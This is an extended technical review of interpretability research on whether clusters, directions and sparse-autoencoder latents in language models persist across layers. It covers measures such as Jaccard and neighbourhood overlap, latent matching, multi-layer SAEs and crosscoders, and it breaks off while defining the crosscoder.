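If A has 100 tokens, B has 120, and 80 are in both, then together they contain 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 different tokens, and J = 80/140 ≈ 0.57. If the two clusters were drawn at random from 200,000 tokens, we would expect them to share only 100 × 120 / 200,000 = 0.06 tokens, so chance does not explain an overlap of 80.

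In practice, a researcher would compare A with all 1,000 clusters at the other layer and keep the best match, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If tokens were assigned at random to 1,000 clusters of 200 tokens each, the best match would typically share two tokens with A. That is far below 80, but the chance baseline should also take the best match from all 1,000 clusters.

Jaccard overlap also treats a merger as a poor match. If all 100 tokens of cluster A end up in a 400-token cluster B at the next layer, J is 100/400 = 0.25, even though A's tokens have all stayed together. It therefore helps to report what share of A is in B and what share of B comes from A. Mergers probably matter because the algorithm produces 1,000 clusters at every layer, so if two groups merge, another group has to split elsewhere.

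High overlap between neighbouring layers doesn't guarantee much overlap between distant ones. Suppose 90% of a cluster's members stay together at each step, and which tokens leave at one step has no bearing on which leave at the next. There are eleven steps from layer 1 to layer 12, so the share that survives all of them is

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31.

If tokens leave a cluster independently, about 94% would have to stay at each step for half the original members to remain at layer 12. But a cluster might have a stable core of 90 tokens and 10 loosely attached ones that come and go, in which case about 90% could still be together at layer 12. Averages over neighbouring layers can't distinguish these cases, so the test should compare every pair of layers.

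### Separating persistent concepts from repeated words

Even a high overlap could arise merely because the clusters group occurrences of the same word. The ConceptX data of Sajjad and colleagues includes up to ten occurrences of each word. At the embedding layer, the occurrences of "Monday" differ only in the position information that BERT adds, so their vectors start out close together. The residual stream carries this shared starting point forward, which may keep the vectors close at every layer.

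This raises the overlap expected by chance. Suppose the cluster of 100 tokens consists of ten words with ten occurrences each, and at the next layer the words scatter at random but each word's occurrences stay together. The best match then shares at least ten tokens with the original cluster, compared with about two when tokens scatter individually. The overlap is higher because the occurrences of one word stayed together, even though no group of words did.

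A suitable null baseline would therefore shuffle whole words between clusters, keeping the occurrences of each word together. Another control is to ignore pairs of tokens that are the same word and measure how often two different words that share a cluster at one layer also share one at the next. A "days of the week" cluster would pass this control if "Monday" and "Tuesday" stayed together.

But even this might reflect little more than the lookup table, where the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are probably already similar. Words with several meanings are a stricter test. Suppose a cluster at layer 5 contains "train" only where it means the vehicle, and the same occurrences are grouped together again at layer 6, without any where "train" is a verb. Then the model must have used context to separate the two meanings, and the separation persists across both layers.

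### Clusters before and after fine-tuning

The closest thing to a direct test compares a model's clusters before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one task. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT separately for each of three tasks: classifying the sentiment of sentences, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. They ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned versions and produced 600 clusters at each layer of both.

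They then compared every layer of the original model with every layer of the fine-tuned one. Twelve layers plus the embedding layer give 13 × 13 = 169 comparisons. The researchers treated each cluster as a set of different words and considered only clusters with more than five. They counted a match when at least 95% of the words in one cluster also appeared in the other.

For the sentiment task, the overlap was high in the lower layers and declined with depth until it had practically disappeared. At the embedding layer, 52% of clusters matched in BERT, 46% in XLM-R and 38% in ALBERT. ALBERT changed most, with overlap only in the first two or three layers. Durrani and colleagues suggest this is because its layers share their weights, so the model can't adapt its upper layers to the task without also changing its lower ones.

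The figures for the embedding layer are low for a layer that has no context to reorganise. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning substantially changes all the layers. Slight shifts in the vectors may instead lead the algorithm to draw different boundaries, so many clusters would fail to match even if the model had hardly changed. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many clusters match when the same layer is clustered twice with small disturbances.

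The matching rule also has two weaknesses as a measure of persistence. It divides the number of shared words by the size of only one cluster, so a cluster of 20 words matches any larger cluster that contains 19 of them, even one with 400 words. It also compares words rather than occurrences, so "train" the vehicle and "train" the verb count as the same member, and the grid can't show whether a model separates two senses of a word.

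XLM-R's grid gives a hint about whether clusters persist across layers within a single model. Some clusters from higher layers of the original model matched clusters at lower layers of the fine-tuned one. Durrani and colleagues infer that concepts moved down through the network during fine-tuning. But if the original model already had the same cluster at layers 4 and 8, and fine-tuning left layer 4 unchanged, the cluster at the original layer 8 would match the one at the fine-tuned layer 4 without anything having moved. Comparing the original model's layers with each other would show which explanation is right and directly test whether clusters persist across them.

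The clusters in the upper layers depended strongly on the task the model was fine-tuned for. In the original BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters aligned with a part of speech. That share rose to about 84% in the final layers after fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging, and dropped below 5% after fine-tuning for sentiment. Many late clusters in the sentiment model instead contained words that occurred only in positive sentences or only in negative ones.

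To try to change the model's predictions, Durrani and colleagues took words from the negative clusters among these late clusters and placed them, one at a time, in front of sentences that the model had classed as positive. Words from the five strongest clusters at layers 10, 11 and 12 of BERT flipped the prediction in 43.6%, 41.2% and 43.4% of cases respectively. The added word passes through the whole network from the input onwards, so the experiment doesn't tie the effect to any layer. The similar rates might mean that the same clusters recur at all three layers, but other strongly negative words might have worked equally well.

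### Comparing neighbours instead of clusters

Clusters have boundaries that the algorithm chose, and a small change in the vectors can move them. Neighbourhood overlap avoids this problem by comparing each token's nearest neighbours at two layers. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) defines it, for layers l and m, as

χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (nᵢ / k),

where N is the number of data points, k is the number of neighbours considered, and nᵢ is how many of point i's k nearest neighbours are the same at both layers. If a token keeps seven of its ten nearest neighbours, it contributes 0.7 to the average. Among 200,000 tokens, the value expected by chance is 10/200,000, or 0.00005.

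The 2023 paper also defines a version for labelled data, which measures the fraction of a point's neighbours that share its label. This version has the same limitation as counting aligned clusters. A noun whose ten neighbours are all nouns at both layers would score 1 each time, even if the second ten were entirely different words from the first. Only the comparison between layers would detect the change, giving that noun a value of 0.

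Neighbourhood overlap needs the same control for repeated words. If each word has ten occurrences and k is 10, nine of a token's ten neighbours could be other occurrences of its own word at both layers. The overlap would then be at least 0.9, even if the token's relation to every other word had changed. Excluding occurrences of the same word from the neighbours would solve this.

A low neighbourhood overlap doesn't rule out persistent clusters either. If a cluster of 200 tokens stayed intact from one layer to the next but the distances inside it were reshuffled at random, each token would keep on average only 10 × 10/199, or about 0.5, of its ten neighbours. The neighbourhood overlap would be 0.05, while the cluster's Jaccard overlap would be 1. Neighbourhood overlap therefore measures a finer kind of persistence and is best used together with a comparison of clusters.

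The 2023 paper applied the measure to models of proteins and images, so its values don't show how stable the neighbourhoods of words are. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) examines four language models, two encoders (ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large) and two decoders (gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B). It tracks intrinsic dimensionality, the smallest number of independent variables that can describe a set of vectors without losing much information. This number rises and falls at earlier layers for closed-class (grammatical) words than for open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. The paper attributes these changes to a reorganisation of neighbourhoods, and therefore of the relations between words in a sentence.

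A single figure for the overlap between two layers could hide differences between kinds of word if their neighbourhoods reorganise at different depths. Dalvi and colleagues couldn't have seen this difference in their clusters because they had removed closed-class words from their data. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* also finds that encoders and decoders develop differently across layers, so BERT's trends may not hold for generative models.

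### Concepts that are readable at every depth

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) appears at first to show very strong persistence in generative models. The researchers looked for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, at every layer of four models. They ran each vocabulary token through the model by itself and recorded only whether each entry of its hidden representation was positive or negative.

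For a given concept and a given entry, let p₊ be the share of the concept's example tokens for which the entry is positive, and p₋ the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The entry's score is

(1 + |p₊ − p₋|) / 2.

If an entry is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other tokens, its score is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. The researchers counted a concept as detectable at a layer if at least one entry scored 0.75 or more. Averaged over the concepts, the best entry's score hardly changed with depth:

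| Depth | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 3.5-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.889 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 75% | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| 100% | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.849 | 0.866 |

Between 98% and 100% of the concepts were detectable at every depth, though only 171 could be tested in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller. By comparison, the best entry for a random set of 50 tokens usually scored no more than about 0.65.

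These results show only that the information can be read out at every layer, which is the weakest form of persistence. Nalagatla and colleagues chose the best entries afresh at each layer, so the entry that marks animals at layer 8 might not do so at layer 9. The tokens also had no context, and the embedding matrix alone, before any layer had acted, was enough to detect all 175 concepts in Gemma and Qwen 3.5-4B, 170 in Qwen3-32B and 163 of 171 in Mistral. The later layers may therefore be preserving information about the input word without grouping words the same way at each layer.

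The number of detectable concepts may also be too high. The main text gives 50 example tokens per concept, but an appendix on Gemma puts the median number of single-token examples at 11. An entry that is positive for half the vocabulary has about a 1 in 2,048 chance of being positive for all 11 tokens in a random set, which would give it a score of exactly 0.75. A model such as Qwen 3.5-4B has 2,560 entries, so chance alone could often produce one that passes. The average scores of 0.85 and above are harder to explain by chance.

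When Nalagatla and colleagues looked for groups without naming the concepts in advance, the number of groups did change with depth. They started from a fixed set of seed tokens, found the tokens whose patterns of signs were most similar to each seed's, and divided them into groups. The neighbours of "France", for example, split into names for its capital and names of other countries. The number of groups was high near the embedding layer, fell to a low point between 22% and 33% of the way through all four models, and then rose again.

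The seeds and settings were the same at every layer, so the dip probably reflects a change in how the vectors are arranged. Detection of the named concepts stayed almost level over the same range, so information can remain readable while the vectors' neighbourhoods change. The curve shows only how many groups were found, so the recovery doesn't show that the earlier groups came back. Within a layer, the researchers merged groups from different seeds when their Jaccard overlap was at least 0.90. Applying the same measure between layers would show whether the groups after the dip have the same members as those before it.

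A token's neighbours can change a lot across layers when the model reads it in context. Nalagatla and colleagues gave a model the prompt "the capital of France is" and found the vocabulary tokens whose signs were most similar to those at the last position. By 12% of the depth, these included "capital", "city" and "currency". By 38%, they included "London", "Madrid" and "Paris", and near 75%, "Paris" dominated. The topic stayed related throughout, but an early cluster of words about capitals would differ from a middle-layer cluster of city names.

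Some information also becomes harder to read partway through a model. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained probes to identify the language of a sentence from one token's hidden representation in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. Accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14 and then recovered, so comparing only the early and final layers would miss the decline. Early in training, accuracy had been high at every layer. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the middle layers come to represent meaning in a way that depends less on language, while the final layers need to identify the language to predict the next token.

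## Do the directions that stand for concepts stay the same across layers?

A concept's direction can stay the same while the clusters around it change, so directions must be tested separately. There is reason to expect directions to persist, because the residual stream is a running sum of what each layer adds. The vector that the embedding layer supplies for "Scott" is still part of that sum at layer 20 unless some layer cancels it.

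Let v be a direction of length 1 and x a token's hidden representation. The dot product x · v measures how far x extends along v. When a layer adds an output u, this becomes

(x + u) · v = x · v + u · v.

If x · v is 6 and the layer adds a vector u at right angles to v, the dot product with v is still 6. To cancel it, the layer would have to add −6 along v.

This kind of persistence is copying, and it happens even if no later layer uses v. To show that the model reuses the concept, researchers need evidence that a later layer reads the direction and that that layer's output depends on it.

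A copied direction can also become a smaller part of the hidden vector even if no layer erases it. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that hidden representations grow longer on average with depth. For example, if the vector x keeps a component of 6 along v while its length grows from 10 to 60, the cosine similarity between x and v (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) drops from 0.6 to 0.1. Modern transformers rescale the vector before each block processes it, so later blocks receive a weaker signal along v.

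### Matching latents by their weights

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that this training doesn't link one layer's latents to another's. Across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1, the paper found more than 150 latents whose descriptions mention coffee, but only three had exactly the same description, so the descriptions alone don't show which latents belong together.

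Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair latents by comparing the SAEs' weights. Their method, SAE Match, needs no text. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i at layer A and e_π(i) is the direction of its partner at layer B, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − e_π(i)‖².

The main experiments also include the encoder weights. Decoder directions alone worked about as well, but encoder weights alone gave poor matches.

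The method pairs latents one-to-one, so every latent gets a match, even if no good one exists. Suppose layer A has an apostrophe latent with direction (1, 0) and a coffee latent with direction (0, 1), while layer B has latents with directions (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0). Pairing the apostrophe latent with (1, 0.1) and the coffee latent with (−1, 0) gives a total squared distance of 0.01 + 2 = 2.01. The other pairing gives 5.81, so the method uses the first, although the coffee latent has nothing in common with its match. A large distance can reveal such a pair. When Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, paired latents tended to have similar meanings if the distance between them was small, but not if it was large.

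The SAEs for Gemma 2 are harder to compare across layers because each latent has its own activation threshold θ. The latent is zero unless its encoder value exceeds θ, in which case it equals that value. The average threshold grows with depth, as does the length of the hidden representations. SAE Match therefore "folds" the threshold into the weights by dividing the encoder weights by θ, multiplying the latent's direction d by θ, and setting the threshold to 1. For example, if θ is 5 and the encoder value is 8, the latent contributes 8d before folding. After folding, the encoder value is 8/5 = 1.6, which exceeds the new threshold of 1, and the contribution is 1.6 × 5d = 8d. Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but distances between the folded directions also reflect how large the latents' contributions typically are.

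Researchers can compare distant layers by matching their latents directly or by chaining the matches between neighbouring layers. If latent 40 at layer 10 matches latent 7 at layer 11, which matches latent 93 at layer 12, the chain links latent 40 to latent 93. If one match is wrong, the rest of the chain follows the wrong latent.

### What the matches showed in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on the SAEs that Google released for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer. GPT-4o had written a description of each latent, and a smaller version of GPT-4o compared the descriptions of matched latents and labelled each pair "SAME", "MAYBE" or "DIFFERENT". Each experiment followed 100 chains through 16 layers, which required about 1,600 comparisons.

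Almost no pairs were judged "SAME" before about layer 10, and the share rose after that. The standard for "SAME" was fairly loose. The example in the instructions paired "words related to data labeling and classification" with "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format". Matched latents were also less likely to be active together in the early layers, but the probability didn't fall to zero, so some matches there may be real even though their descriptions differ.

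Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matches mainly to uneven sparsity. The SAEs at layers 0 to 5 had on average 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 latents active per token, and an SAE with 141 active latents may divide the same information differently from one with 59. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active latents, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer better. But uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the original SAEs at layers 5 to 10 had similar numbers, between 68 and 77, and their matches were still poor. The researchers also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe.

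The researchers then matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 with latents in every later layer. The descriptions of matched latents gradually became less similar with distance, but remained substantially similar for about five layers. Chaining matches through the layers in between worked for nearby layers, but became worse than direct matching over longer distances. The matching method may cause some of the decline with distance. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compared matching methods on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, using neighbouring layers, the middle and last layers, and the first and last layers. It reports that its own method found more similar pairs in all three cases, and that the other methods were less accurate when matching across many layers.

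Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the hidden representation at layer t, passed each latent's activity to its partner at layer t + 1, and reconstructed that layer's representation from the partners' directions. From layer 10 onwards, this hardly harmed the model's predictions. However, simply using the SAE's reconstruction of layer t as the representation at layer t + 1 worked at least as well. In a more detailed test at layers 20 and 21, it harmed the predictions less than matching did. The success of layer skipping therefore reflects how similar neighbouring representations already are, and doesn't show that the model reuses the matched concepts.

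### Tracing where a latent comes from

SAE Match compares only the residual stream before and after a layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, add SAEs for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which lets them ask what a layer contributed. They start from a latent in the residual stream after a layer and look for its closest ancestor at each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the feed-forward output. If f is the latent's direction and d_k runs through the directions at place P, all of length 1, the score is

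s(P) = max_k (f · d_k).

This is the cosine similarity to the closest direction. The pattern of scores suggests an origin:

| Similarity to the previous residual stream | Similarity to a block's output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: carried over and changed by a block |
| Low | High | Newborn: created by a block at this layer |
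| Low | Low | Not explained by this measure |

The method lets several latents share an ancestor, so a latent can be paired with its best match even if another latent has the same one. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2, this rule reconstructed the later layer better than one-to-one matching did. Folding made almost no difference to the pairings, but it improved the representations reconstructed from them.

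Laptev and colleagues checked the scores against activity on general web text, short stories, mathematical text and computer code. For each active latent, they recorded which of its three candidate ancestors were active on the same token. Similar directions tended to be active together, but the largest group of latents had no active ancestor, which the researchers attribute to sporadic activity or matching errors. The same latent could also fall into different groups on different tokens, so "newborn" may describe a latent's origin in only one context.

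After layer 18, fewer latents had only a feed-forward ancestor, and more had only an ancestor in the previous residual stream. Laptev and colleagues infer that late layers form fewer new latents. This fits the better matches SAE Match found in later layers, but we would also expect it if late layers mostly copy their input.

To test for a causal link, the researchers removed an ancestor's contribution and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest ancestor worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When a latent had ancestors in several places, switching it off usually required removing all of them.

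However, for ancestors in the residual stream, this result follows largely from addition. Subtracting a contribution before a layer also subtracts it from the sum after the layer, unless the layer's blocks compensate. A later latent with nearly the same direction will then weaken even if neither block used that direction. The experiment confirms that the contribution passes from one layer to the next, but showing that the model uses it would require a further test.

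*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines what a feed-forward block adds, using layers 7 and 8 of the small model Pythia-160M. It searches for triples in which an earlier latent and an update from the block together lead to a later latent. It doesn't rely only on how similar their directions are, because it also removes the update's contribution from the block's output and measures how the later latent changes.

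### When an ancestor has a different meaning

Laptev and colleagues build flow graphs by linking the closest ancestors from layer to layer. One of their graphs ends at layer 24 with a latent for particle physics and the Standard Model. At layer 7, the graph passes through a latent that has a similarity of only 0.3 to its ancestor in the residual stream, a latent about dark matter, but 0.82 to a feed-forward latent about datasets and measurements. The graph therefore traces a possible history of the layer-24 latent, but the model has not carried that latent's direction unchanged through the layers.

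Another graph starts from a layer-12 latent described as representing mentions of London. Its ancestors in the first half of the model concern fashion. Earlier research had found that strengthening this latent made a model write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the latent kept some of its ancestors' meaning, which could explain this effect. They already knew about the effect when they examined the graph, so their explanation would be more convincing if graphs could predict such effects in advance.

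The researchers also used flow graphs for steering, which means changing hidden representations to make a model write more or less about a subject. To suppress scientific concepts, they started with ten latents for subjects such as gravity and quantum theory, and added related latents from the flow graphs. The model continued the sentence "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". A language model scored each text for the subject and for coherence, and the researchers combined the scores, after scaling, as

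(1 − presence of the subject) × coherence.

Suppressing latents across several layers gave better scores than suppressing only the original ten latents, and the scores depended less on the exact strength of the intervention. Separate tests steered text toward anger, mental health, weddings and religion. Steering at all layers up to a chosen one generally strengthened the subject more than steering at a single layer, but often made the text less coherent.

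These results show that flow graphs can help researchers find useful latents, but they are weaker evidence that one concept persists across layers. The baseline for suppression used only the starting latents, so some of the gain may come from intervening in more places. Interventions also add up in the residual stream. Adding 2 along the same direction at each of three layers gives a total of 6, even if the model uses that direction at no more than one of them. A fairer control would apply equally strong changes at the same layers, using related latents that aren't on the graph.

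### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoid matching by training a single SAE, which they call a multi-layer SAE, on residual stream vectors from every layer. It receives each layer's vector as a separate example, so latent 40 has the same direction at layer 3 and layer 9, and the researchers can see which layers it is active in. They rejected using one set of activations for all layers, as crosscoders do, because it would hide this information.

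Because the residual stream preserves information, the researchers expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active. They trained their main SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each SAE kept only the 32 most active latents for each token at each layer.

To measure how an active latent spreads over layers, they divide its activity at each layer by its total for that token. If h_j(x_t,ℓ) is the activity of latent j on token t at layer ℓ, the share at that layer is

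P(L = ℓ | T = t, J = j) = h_j(x_t,ℓ) / Σ_ℓ′ h_j(x_t,ℓ′).

Suppose a latent's activity at layers 1 to 6 is 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. All of it is at layer 3, so the variance of L is 0. If the activity is instead 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, a third of it is at each of layers 2, 3 and 4, and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.

A latent can be active at only one layer for each token and still look widely spread across layers when researchers combine many tokens. If it is active only at layer 2 for "Paris" and only at layer 5 for "Madrid", the variance of its active layer is 0 for each token. Combining the two tokens with equal weight gives a mean layer of 3.5 and a variance of 1.5² = 2.25.

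Lawson and colleagues found this pattern over 10 million tokens. When they combined tokens, the average variance for one latent was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents together. For a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its combined variance. The abstract puts this difference at "about two orders of magnitude", which fits the 1% figure, but 10% is a factor of ten. Plots for a single prompt also showed most latents active at only one layer.

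In the larger Pythia models, latents were active at more layers and the representations at neighbouring layers were more alike. So the results for these small models may understate persistence in larger ones.

The model might keep each concept but rotate the whole space a little at every layer, so a fixed direction could not follow the concept. Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying the tuned lens before the SAE. The tuned lens is a set of learned linear transformations, one for each layer, that translate hidden representations into the form used at the last layer. With the lens, latents spread over somewhat more layers for single tokens, while the combined measure of spread fell to around 40% of the total. The overall pattern remained. But the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it may miss changes of direction that have little effect on those predictions.

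### How both results can be true

The matching studies found latents that last for several layers, while Lawson and colleagues found latents that are usually active at one. These studies measure different things. SAE Match compares the dictionaries at two layers, and a "city" direction could be in both even if "Paris" activates it only at layer 12 and "Madrid" only at layer 13. Lawson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they combined many tokens. A direction persists for a single token only if it is active at both layers on that token. The matching score in SAE Match comes close to measuring this, since it records how often paired latents are active together.

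Separate SAEs can also track a direction that gradually turns. Suppose a concept's direction rotates by 20 degrees at each layer. Directions in neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so they match closely. After four layers, the direction is 80 degrees from where it started, and the similarity is 0.17. A chain of matches would connect these almost unrelated directions, while a single SAE would need several latents, each active for only a few layers.

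The limit of 32 active latents may shorten the measured lifespans further. Lawson and colleagues rescale each vector before it enters the SAE, so if a direction's contribution stays the same size while the vector grows across layers, the rescaled contribution shrinks. The direction's latent could then drop out of the top 32 even though the direction is still there.

The variance ratios also allow for persistence over a few layers. Suppose a model has 26 layers and a latent is equally active at five neighbouring layers for a given token. The variance for that token is 2. If all latents together were spread evenly over the 26 layers, their variance would be about 56, and a latent with 70% of that would have a combined variance of about 39. The ratio 2/39 is about 5%, well inside the range of 1 to 10%. The plots are therefore stronger evidence than the ratios that latents are active at a single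 layer. The ratios do rule out that a typical latent switches on early and remains active to the end.

### The latents that persist most are often names

Even where a direction persists, it may stand for something as simple as the current word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of SAEs, each trained differently. They focused on single-token latents, which respond mainly to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN".

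The strict definition uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most. The gap between the strongest activation and the next must be at least 30% of the strongest. At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be the same word or a variant, and the token must start a word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents met this definition, 331 of them at layer 0.

Many directions change sharply after layer 0. In GPT-2, 86.8% of layer-0 latents had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, compared with 16.0% at the step from layer 1 to layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and fewer than 5% lacked a counterpart at later steps. A similarity of 0.3 is a low threshold, equivalent to an angle of about 73 degrees and only three times the average for random pairs. Each latent also has thousands of possible counterparts. This may explain why most early latents in Gemma-2-2B had a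 counterpart in this study, although SAE Match found almost no early pairs with the same description.

Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main dimensions of the directions at neighbouring layers. They scored the overlap from 0, for subspaces at right angles, to 1, for identical subspaces. GPT-2's score rose from 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 to above 0.9 afterwards. Gemma-2-2B's score started at 0.23 and averaged 0.51 from layer 5 on, so its main directions kept changing.

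To find out whether similar directions also have similar meanings, the researchers compared the automatically written descriptions of matched latents. They expressed the similarity of each pair's directions as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for random pairs:

| Model | Description similarity, Z above 50 | Description similarity, Z below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.682 | 0.157 |
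| Gemma-2-2B | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Very similar directions tend to have similar descriptions. But when the researchers inspected the strongest pairs, most consisted of single-token latents for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", and the descriptions at layers 5 and 6 mentioned the same name. By the study's strict definition, GPT-2 has only two single-token latents at each of these layers, so either there were very few strong pairs or many of the latents in them don't meet the definition.

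Cho and colleagues conclude that similar directions reflect continuity of meaning, but for names, copying explains the result just as well. The name is already in the input, and the residual stream carries its embedding forward. The study's measurements support this explanation, since the directions of single-token latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 to their token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for other latents. Showing that a concept the model computes persists would require finding similar directions across layers for something absent from the embedding, such as whether "train" is a verb in a given sentence.

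### What removing single-token latents does

In the same study, Cho and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the model's output. They selected latents whose directions pointed towards one token's embedding, subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active, and measured the change in the model's score for that token. They compared this change with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the selected latents lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers.

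The effects were often small. For proper nouns, the token's logit dropped by 0.070 on average, which lowers its odds relative to any other token by about 7%. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The researchers also compared the latents with controls whose directions were as close as possible to the same token's embedding. The single-token latents had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests, so closeness to the embedding does not account for the whole effect.

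At the position of "Scott", a generative model predicts the token after "Scott". The test measures how much the model favours "Scott" itself as that next token, even though "Scott" is rarely the correct continuation. Removing a direction that resembles a word can lower that word's score without making the model worse at predicting the text, so the test is limited as evidence that the direction is necessary.

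In Gemma-2-2B, with Google's SAEs, removing single-token latents lowered the score by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter, but early removals caused more disruption in the layers that followed. This suggests that single-token latents can play different causal roles at different depths. However, the experiments didn't remove each member of a matched pair in turn, so they don't show whether a latent and its counterpart serve the same function.

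The effect also depended on which SAE the researchers used. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs each had a latent for "al", as in "et al." Removing the latent lowered the score by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other. In the full-depth tests, removing a latent barely changed its token's rank at the same layer for 96 to 98% of latents in Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model, compared with 62 to 71% for Google's SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. Either the SAEs or the language models could be responsible for this second difference, since both varied, though Cho and colleagues emphasise the SAE families.

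### Contradictory answers from different layers

Nicolson and colleagues tested persistence for directions that researchers choose in advance, the concept activation vectors. For a vector v₁ at one layer and v₂ at a later one, they measured the departure from their strict definition of consistency as

‖f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂)‖,

where f is the part of the network between the layers. For "striped" in an image classifier, this error was smaller than for random vectors but never zero. Even when the researchers searched for the v₂ that made the error as small as possible, some error remained. The two vectors had something in common, but they were not interchangeable.

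When a concept's direction changes between layers, explanations based on it can contradict each other. The researchers trained an image classifier on artificial images of coloured shapes and tested whether the concept "cross" made the class "solid red squares" more or less likely. The test indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The image classifier encoded shape well at both layers, since separate classifiers trained to detect shape concepts were more than 93% accurate at every layer. In a second image classifier, trained on photographs, the test at a late layer indicated that "striped" made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while tests at earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

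Layers usually agreed on whether the influence was positive or negative. Nicolson and colleagues scored this agreement from 0, for an even split, to 1, for complete agreement. If three of four layers agree, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for the photographs, which means that about 93% of layers agreed for the photographs. But 23% of the scores for the artificial images and 14% for the photographs were 0.5 or lower. The researchers recommend testing a concept at several layers because testing only one can be misleading.

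All these measurements come from image classifiers, mainly convolutional networks, so the rates of disagreement may be different in language models. The mathematical argument is more general. In a transformer, the step from one layer to the next has the form f(a) = a + u(a), where u(a) is what the layer adds. Substituting this into the definition of consistency gives

u(a + v₁) − u(a) = v₂ − v₁ for every input.

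A layer whose output doesn't depend on v₁ meets this condition, because v₁ passes through unchanged and v₂ equals v₁. A layer whose output does depend on v₁ meets it only if v₁ changes the output in exactly the same way in every context. The condition fails, for example, if the model uses "is a name" differently in a list of footballers and in the signature of a letter. Perfect consistency across layers is therefore easiest for directions that the layers in between don't use.

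## Can a single dictionary of concepts cover several layers?

With a dictionary shared between layers, researchers would not have to match latents from separate SAEs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, proposed the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in a token's hidden representations at several layers together and rebuilds all of them from one set of latents.

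The note gives a hypothetical example of the duplication this could remove. Two concepts are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents (2 × 5 + 3) to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found duplication in practice while working on *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's release of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. When they tried to start a multi-layer dictionary by joining latents from single-layer SAEs, latents from different layers often represented "more or less the same concept".

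Another reason to share a dictionary is that several layers may build one concept together. Two neighbouring layers can each add part of a concept to the residual stream, almost as if they worked in parallel. An SAE trained on the output of one layer would capture only the part that layer adds.

### How a crosscoder works

Let a_l be a token's hidden representation at layer l, and suppose the crosscoder covers L layers. The encoder adds up contributions from all of them:

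f = ReLU(W_enc,1 a₁ + W_enc,2 a₂ + … + W_enc,L a_L + b_enc).

A separate decoder for each layer then rebuilds that layer's representation from the same activities f:

â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l.

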